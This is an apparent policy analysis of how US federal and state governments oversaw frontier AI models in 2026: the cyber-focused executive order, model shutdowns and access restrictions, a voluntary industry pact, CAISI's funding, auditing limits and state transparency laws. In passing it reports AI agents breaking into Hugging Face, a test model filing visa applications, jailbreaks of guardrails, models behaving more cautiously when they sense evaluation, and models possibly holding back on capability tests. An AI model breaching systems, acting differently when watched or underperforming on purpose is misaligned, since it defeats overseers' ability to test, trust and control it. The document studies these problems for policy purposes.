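The White House began to change its policy in the spring of 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In April Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could find obscure software flaws and work out how to exploit them, greatly shortening a hacker's job, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic says the model has found thousands of vulnerabilities. The company let only selected partners use it, through a program called Project Glasswing.

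Mythos probably impressed officials more than earlier warnings had because they could judge its abilities directly instead of relying on a forecast. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, has the expertise to evaluate a hacking tool. The government also had reason to want such a tool and to keep it from China. The order that followed deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, which suggests that officials were worried about one concrete threat and had not changed their minds about AI risk in general.

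Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 but called off the signing. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text he signed on June 2 was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22. But the industry had won an important concession, according to SiliconANGLE, which reports that the review period was cut from 90 days in the original draft to at most 30.

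### What the June order asks for

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins with Trump's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of it is about computer security. It directs agencies to protect federal networks, help rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools, and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the repair of software flaws. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

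The part about new models gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to create a testing process. A developer training a model that it expects to be good at hacking can ask the government to assess the model with a classified set of standard tests. The director of the NSA then decides whether the model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model".

If they do, Cedar can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order contains no instructions for officials if the tests go badly. Cedar can also decline to take part at any stage.

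Trump included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The clause leaves open whether officials could block a release under a different law. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court. If officials kept Cedar waiting for 60 days, it could not sue them for breaking the order's 30-day limit.

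Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but says it sets up a substantial process for reviewing models before release. The process is limited to models with strong hacking capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not qualify as a covered frontier model if its hacking ability were mediocre.

### The shutdown of Mythos and Fable

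The administration went beyond the order within ten days. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5 and a consumer version, Fable 5, which had guardrails against misuse. At 5:31 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received the export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models.

The ban on foreign nationals using the models covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

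People involved disagree about the reason for the directive. David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails. He said officials asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the directive when Amodei refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his account and traces the warning to Amazon. But *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

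Both reasons may be true. *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* (Duque, 2026) reports that the directive did not specify the security problem. Outsiders therefore cannot check either reason against it, and it is hard to say whether a complete shutdown was proportionate. A jailbreak that lets anyone use Mythos-level hacking skills would be a good reason to withdraw Fable, but a minor jailbreak would not.

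The shutdown was temporary. Sacks said the administration wanted Fable to be generally available again once Anthropic had fixed the problem, and Anthropic has since started selling newer versions to the public.

### The request to OpenAI

On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the national cyber director's office and the science policy office. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

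Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", which would give them a veto over each one. OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, described a weaker government role, saying only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but had not anticipated such severe limits, which held it to about 20 partners at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

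Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. The company also said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer networks. The limited preview began on June 26, and OpenAI scheduled the wider release for July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

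The restriction lasted about two weeks, and OpenAI's account of it mentions no legal order. It was still effective, since OpenAI did something it disliked and gave up sales in the meantime. Altman had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models after it refused a government request. OpenAI may have cooperated willingly, as it said, and also concluded that refusing would be dangerous.

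The episode shows much less about safety. OpenAI said it would keep testing GPT-5.6 during the preview, but officials have not explained what they were looking for or whether they found it.

### Approved partners and an unpublished framework

By mid-July the government was reportedly controlling access more routinely. CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that a program called Gold Eagle now decided which organizations could use the companies' most sensitive models. The government had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Mythos and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI program. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

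Trump's order had said developers could "collaborate" with the government to select trusted partners. If CNBC's sources are right, officials had turned that collaboration into a power to veto individual customers.

OpenAI asked in June for a repeatable process, and the administration offered one in August. On August 4, officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to discuss a voluntary framework for reviewing models before launch. The officials did not plan to publish the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy.

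The order classified only the benchmarking process. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a list of the government's hacking tests might help attackers, as well as developers who wanted to train a model to pass. The order did not require secrecy about how a company applies, how long officials may take or how they choose partners. A startup that was not at the meeting needs those details most. Without them, the public cannot tell whether officials treat the president's critics and supporters alike.

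### The Joint Commitment

Trump and six technology executives signed a pact formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on September 29. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the document's "four layers of controls and audits". Each company is to have:

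1. **Internal controls** to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team** with the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
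3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to oversee this work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Unlike the June order, this covers biological and chemical threats and accidents like the one at Hugging Face. It also applies during training, while the order's 30-day review comes shortly before release. Anthropic had already let METR review its work, so it has to change little to meet the third commitment, but xAI has to change more because it had stayed out of METR's pilot study.

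But the four commitments do not include publishing an audit, giving it to the government or holding back a model that an auditor considers dangerous. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce them. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories did write that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

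On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The new term does not change anyone's powers.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on October 4. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, federal personnel director Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

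The task force had its first case within days. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that delays in reporting such incidents "will not be tolerated", but they identified no law that would let them punish late reporting.

On October 15 the task force adopted its charter and started a 120-day clock, which runs out on February 12, 2027. Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers are to write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. The task force's members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account of the meeting cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day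 clock* (Stan, 2026).

The September pact had no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on five dates at a meeting on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
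| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

There is no penalty for missing any of these deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the underlying pact as a "nonbinding accord". The last item is especially weak, because a company that aimed to hold the meeting and failed would still have kept its promise.

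The dates still improve on the 2023 commitments, which had no official monitoring. By January 1, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will be embarrassed. It will take longer to learn whether the audits are any good, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no findings when the task force's 120 days end.

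### What could make a company comply?

If a developer refused to test a model or to delay its release, the president would have to look for a power that Congress created for another purpose.

Export controls are the strongest option, as Anthropic's experience showed. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners, including those inside the United States, and it can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without writing a general rule. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review, so a company has few grounds for challenging one quickly.

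But the power is designed to control foreign access, so a developer that could reliably verify its customers' nationality could keep selling to Americans. Using a hosted model also may not count as an export, because the customer receives answers and never gets a copy of the model. The department had previously advised companies that letting a foreign customer run software on an American server does not normally export the software. The rules also generally don't cover software that anyone can freely download, so they are a poor way to control open-weight models.

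The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect reports from developers, also lets the president make companies accept government orders ahead of private ones. That power might force a developer to supply the military with a model, but it is a much weaker basis for banning sales to anyone else. A bold administration could try to justify a ban under the president's separate power to allocate goods and services, but a court might well rule that Congress wrote the act to deal with shortages. Most of the act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

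The government can influence companies that want its business by making testing a condition of a contract or by refusing to buy from them. A developer with enough private customers can refuse the condition and lose only the federal revenue, so the threat is weakest against the largest firms. The government must also have a lawful reason for excluding a supplier, and its use of this power against Anthropic had already reached the courts.

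### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic was supplying its AI model Claude to the Pentagon on the condition that the military not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. War Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February he reportedly threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act to get a version without those limits or to blacklist the company. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national defense and the second that it was a danger.

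Anthropic refused, and Hegseth labeled it a "supply chain risk", which led to several lawsuits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Congress had created the label mainly to keep out suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage or spying. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The first court rulings, both preliminary, were mixed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures after finding that the government had probably been punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The rulings suggest that a company can sometimes get protection from retaliation, but may remain under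 the penalty while it sues.

Hegseth had a fair argument about who should decide how AI is used in war, because voters can remove a president who misuses it but not Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon was also free to find another supplier, and eight other technology companies made deals to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the South China Morning Post's *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX*. But blacklisting Anthropic went well beyond ending a contract, because it also threatened the company's business with other defense contractors.

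The government punished Anthropic in February for keeping limits on its model, then shut down two of its models in June because, according to Sacks, the limits on one were too easy to get around. The February dispute was about what the military could do with the model and the June one was about everyone else, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Sacks denied any connection between the disputes. But the government can use its discretion against a cautious company as easily as against a reckless one, and a company that has been through both disputes could reasonably conclude that pleasing the White House matters more than being careful.

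### How firm the arrangement is

The ratings below cover the June order, the informal requests, the export directive and the September pact together, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Test | How the arrangement does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Only the export directive was binding, and on its face it restricted only foreigners. | Partial |
| Coverage | The order is limited to cyber abilities, and the pact to six companies. | Partial |
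| Information | Officials can examine a model if its developer agrees. The incident-reporting system is unfinished. | Partial |
| Expertise and money | The NSA has deep cyber expertise but no comparable record in biology or loss of control. | Partial |
| Speed | Officials acted against Fable within days of its launch and against GPT-5.6 before its launch. | Pass |
| Independence | The president can dismiss the task force's leaders, and the companies' chief executives can telephone him. | Fail |

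The federal government was also short of recruits for this work. Trump wanted to hire more cyber specialists through the U.S. Tech Force, but it had brought in only ten employees in about six months by the time he signed the June order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Supporters see the arrangement as a sensible beginning, and Zuckerberg said of the September pact that "this is a start". Officials can change a benchmark within weeks as models improve, whereas a statute might lock in the wrong threshold for years. A 30-day review takes up little of a leading developer's head start. Reviewing models now would also give officials practice, and perhaps evidence, before Congress decides whether to make anything compulsory.

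Critics say the administration is in effect licensing AI without a licensing law. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order *AI Governance by Phone Call*. An ordinary licensing law would require officials to apply a published standard, meet a deadline and give reasons that a court could review. OpenAI had none of these protections when it limited GPT-5.6. A company that agrees to a request also gives up most of its chance to challenge it, so courts may never decide whether the government had the power to insist. Secret approval of customers could favor companies with friends in the White House, and outsiders would be unable to prove it.

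People who want stronger safety rules have a different complaint. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, Duball reports. He would presumably still object to the voluntary pact if the White House published all its details.

The critics are right about the process, but calling it "licensing" overstates the government's control. Officials have pressured two companies that had a lot to lose from a conflict with the federal government, but they have not shown that they could stop a developer with no federal contracts, few foreign customers and a willingness to go to court.

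The administration could answer part of the criticism without Congress. It could publish all of the August framework except the classified benchmark, along with a deadline for decisions and the number of models it had reviewed. Smaller developers would then know how to apply, and it would be harder to delay a company's model for political reasons. But publication would not give officials the power to refuse a release or require them to use the influence they have. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended when the White House was satisfied, and no law required it to explain why.

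## Can American regulators keep up with AI?

A law that let officials block a dangerous model would work only if they could recognize one in time. In late 2026, recognizing such models would have fallen largely to CAISI, which the administration had just renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI had little money and no permanent director, and Congress had never established it in law.

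### People and money

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund raised its budget to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs a total of about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most 43 people if CAISI bought no computing power.

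The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the funding Congress gives CAISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The UK institute employs more than 100 technical staff, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 2,800 employees.

| Organization | Approximate yearly budget or spending | Multiple of CAISI's appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | 1 |
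| UK AI Security Institute | $80 million | 8 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $1 billion | 100 |
| Anthropic (computing and infrastructure only) | $40 billion | 4,000 |

These organizations do different jobs. The NRC licenses and inspects reactors, and Anthropic has to train its models, while CAISI only has to test models. The government can also draw on the National Security Agency to judge models' hacking abilities. But Anthropic spends as much as CAISI's yearly appropriation in a little over two hours, and the two compete for the same researchers.

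IFP estimated CAISI's needs by listing the tasks that Trump's officials had given the center and working out the staff each would require. A limited center that could run basic tests for the gravest risks would cost $26 million a year. A center that could do everything on the list would cost $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos appeared.

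IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to AI testing as Britain does. That is a poor target, because testing a model costs about the same in either country. But the $84 million estimate may be too low, because its computing budget is only 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, and agents that work for days at a time use a lot of computing power.

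Members of both parties seem willing to spend more. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it because he could not yet say how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

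The Commerce Department could act sooner. According to a letter from U.S. House members (2026), CAISI's parent agency, NIST, received $1.85 billion in the budget that gave CAISI its $10 million. CAISI's share was about 0.5%, and IFP thinks NIST's leaders could move more of the agency's research money to it.

Hiring would still be hard. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in industry. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", which would bring in people with recent experience. But an evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI in two years has a reason not to offend it. Congress could reduce the temptation by paying senior testers more and making them wait before they join a company they have tested, though the wait would put off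 some good candidates.

A fee on developers is probably the best long-term source of funding. Fees from drug companies paid for the reviewers who sped up FDA approvals in the 1990s, and the NRC collects most of its budget from the companies it regulates. If the five largest AI developers split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in four hours. Congress would need to set the fee and require companies to pay it whatever the testers found, so that no company could threaten to withhold it.

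### Five doublings in 18 months

A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and publish a final version with its reasons. The White House reviews significant rules before both the proposed and final versions are published. In 2009 Congress's audit office examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The Commerce Department still had not finished its AI reporting rule when Biden left office, almost 15 months after his executive order.

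METR tracks AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose a rule takes 18 months to come into force, as most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. If the best model could handle a one-day task when officials began work, its successors could handle a task of 32 working days when the rule took effect. The trend should not be extended to a rule that takes four years, because the same calculation would give an implausible increase of about 10,000 times.

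The estimate of the doubling time is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error of up to 10% in either direction would put the 18-month increase between 23-fold and 47-fold.

The meaning of a 32-fold increase is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, equal multiples of task length were closer to equal steps in difficulty, so the result is mainly a reason not to compare recent progress with that of much earlier models.

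Ramez Naam raises the more serious objection that real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own tests of judgment partly support him. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

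A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, AI's performance on messy work would trail its performance on METR's tasks by about 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing. Regulators therefore have more time to deal with some dangers than with others. Hacking resembles the tasks on which AI improves fastest, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

The 32-fold figure measures how far models might move beyond the ones officials studied. It does not prove that regulation must fail, because some rules stay useful much longer than others. A list of tests designed for today's models might be useless in 18 months, but a duty to report break-ins would apply equally well to later models. Regulators could use the drug law of 1938 to stop thalidomide, which was first made years later, because the law covered any new drug rather than a list of known poisons.

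Duties tied to outcomes have the same advantage. A rule that no model under test may enter another organization's computers would have covered the Hugging Face breach, however OpenAI isolated its agents. OpenAI might have complied with a rule requiring a particular kind of isolation software without preventing the breach. But punishment comes too late if the outcome is a catastrophe, so these duties are most useful against small failures that are early signs of larger ones.

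Congress can also let an agency update the details. The statute could name the dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, while the agency sets the tests and thresholds and revises them every six months. Time horizons would still roughly triple between revisions, but officials can plan for that more easily than for a 32-fold increase. The agency would also need permission to make urgent revisions before taking public comments. Otherwise each revision could take as long as the original rule.

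### What testers and auditors can establish

Frequent testing helps only if the tests are informative, and a tester without legal powers can see only what the developer agrees to show. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, though METR could at least say which conclusions depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's study as showing that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Even a regulator entitled to see the redacted evidence might have been unsure whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because researchers at METR and Anthropic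 had trouble interpreting much of that evidence.

Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which can distort the results because they may behave better than they would elsewhere. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work for AI developers. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do.

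In a December 2026 paper for the UK AI Security Institute, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute has eight times CAISI's funding, so a bigger budget would not by itself solve the problem.

Independent auditors can check whether a company monitored a training run, followed its own release procedure and fixed the faults its staff reported. They can hire hackers to try to steal the model's weights. They can also repeat tests for dangerous abilities. These tests can prove that a model is able to carry out a cyberattack, but not that it is unable to. A model that fails may have held back, or the auditors may not have found the right way to ask. No auditor can yet certify that a highly capable model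 will behave well when it believes nobody is watching.

Auditors also have no agreed standard for this work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to employees more than to documents. He thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. That would make audits expensive, because auditors would compete with developers for the same small group of specialists.

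Under the September pact, each company has promised to hire an auditor by December 31. Because companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have the same reason to be lenient as the Boeing employees who helped certify the 737 MAX. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside companies would improve their access, but they might befriend the people they are judging. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the proposal "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

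There is good experimental evidence that changing who pays makes auditors more honest. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested different rules on a random group of these factories. Their auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The share of factories that auditors falsely reported as meeting the pollution limit fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less.

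A regulator could copy this design and fund it with a levy on AI developers. It would work best for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a company's monitoring was switched on. A second engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but nobody has a comparable instrument for checking an opinion that a model is well aligned.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes another way to keep assessors from depending on developers' money. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they don't rely on AI companies for funding. But they do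 rely on the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of the industry than of the president.

### What the courts have changed

For 40 years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice, called *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can consider the agency's views. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

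Suppose a law requires federal approval for "highly capable" models, and the regulator decides that the phrase covers a small model that is unusually good at hacking. The developer could ask a judge to read the phrase differently, and under *Loper Bright* the judge would not have to defer to the regulator. Congress could instead write that the law covers any model that "the agency determines, by rule, could substantially assist a major cyberattack". The judge would then mostly ask whether the agency had stayed within that power and given good reasons. Vague drafting is therefore riskier after *Loper Bright*, but Congress can still give regulators the power they need to update rules as AI changes quickly.

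The major questions doctrine makes it harder to regulate AI under old laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The EPA had tried to shift electricity generation away from coal under a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act. An agency that claimed a general power to license AI models under the Defense Production Act would face the same objection and probably lose.

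Supporters of the major questions doctrine say that elected legislators should make major policy decisions. Critics reply that judges choose which questions count as major, and that Congress often fails to act on new problems. In practice, the doctrine means that an AI licensing system needs a new statute. If Congress plainly authorized such a system, the doctrine would no longer be much of an obstacle.

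Congress would find it harder to write a law that avoids the effect of *Trump v. Slaughter*. Before the ruling, it could have created an AI commission whose members the president could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Courts would now probably strike down that protection for any agency that writes and enforces rules. The Federal Reserve may remain an exception because of its history, but a new AI regulator could not easily make the same argument.

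CAISI had even less protection. In April its new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later, ABC News reports. In June Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The center had stopped publishing them by November. The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

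Some people think working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. An elected president also has a better claim than a civil servant to decide how much risk the country should accept. But voters cannot judge that decision without seeing what the testers found.

Even if Congress cannot protect the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it can protect the center's findings. It could require CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation within 30 days and send the classified details to congressional committees. The White House would then be breaking the law if it suppressed an unwelcome result. The president could still appoint a director who ran easy tests, so Congress would also need outside experts to review the methods.

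### Which limits would remain

Congress could remove many of these limits with money and a well-drafted statute. It could pay for enough testers within a year or two, though they would need time to learn the work. The statute could give regulators the right to see models and documents, let them update thresholds, and stop companies from choosing their own auditors. It would offer only partial protection against a hostile president.

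No reliable test exists for whether a model has hidden dangerous aims, and Congress cannot create one by passing a law. Research might eventually produce one, but nobody knows when. Until then, a regulator would have to treat a good result on an alignment test as weak evidence that the model is aligned, and look for precautions that work even if it isn't. For instance, developers could isolate models during testing and require a person to approve the models' riskiest actions.

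The regulator could also put the burden of proof on the developer, as the FDA did with thalidomide. But drug companies knew how to run the missing studies. AI developers may not know how to produce convincing evidence that a very capable model is safe, so a strict burden of proof could turn a temporary delay into an indefinite ban. A weaker standard would allow the model to be released before anyone knew whether it was safe.

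## Can state laws supply the constraint?

States can act without the White House or Congress, and the president cannot dismiss the officials who enforce their laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier AI by October 2026. The paper presents mandatory transparency as the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. The state laws are binding, unlike most federal policy on frontier AI, but they are mild because the stronger proposals failed.

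### Three similar laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, replaced S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from California had objected that the dangers it addressed were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. After Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, state senator Scott Wiener wrote a new bill without the audits or the shutdown provision, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

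California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions when it releases the model. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and decide whether to use a model in-house. They must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, normally every three months, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

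The act forbids retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, but Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

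New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, lost much of its strength before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, largely to match California's language (CalMatters, 2025). The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

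Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026 (KPMG, 2026). It is the only one of the three laws that requires independent audits of large developers. Illinois bills that pass by the end of May normally take effect the following January.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the full duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
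| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For some safety staff | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations |
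| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Probably January 1, 2027 |

Other states have moved more slowly. Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills in mid-2026, according to CSIS. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Virginia dropped a plan to create licensed auditors and told a legislative commission to study the idea instead.

The fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies that might pay them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in just over $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million about every 80 seconds. Even a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The total fine could be larger for a long-running breach, because the state laws do not clearly cap what a company owes for each day the breach continues.

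### The first year of SB 53

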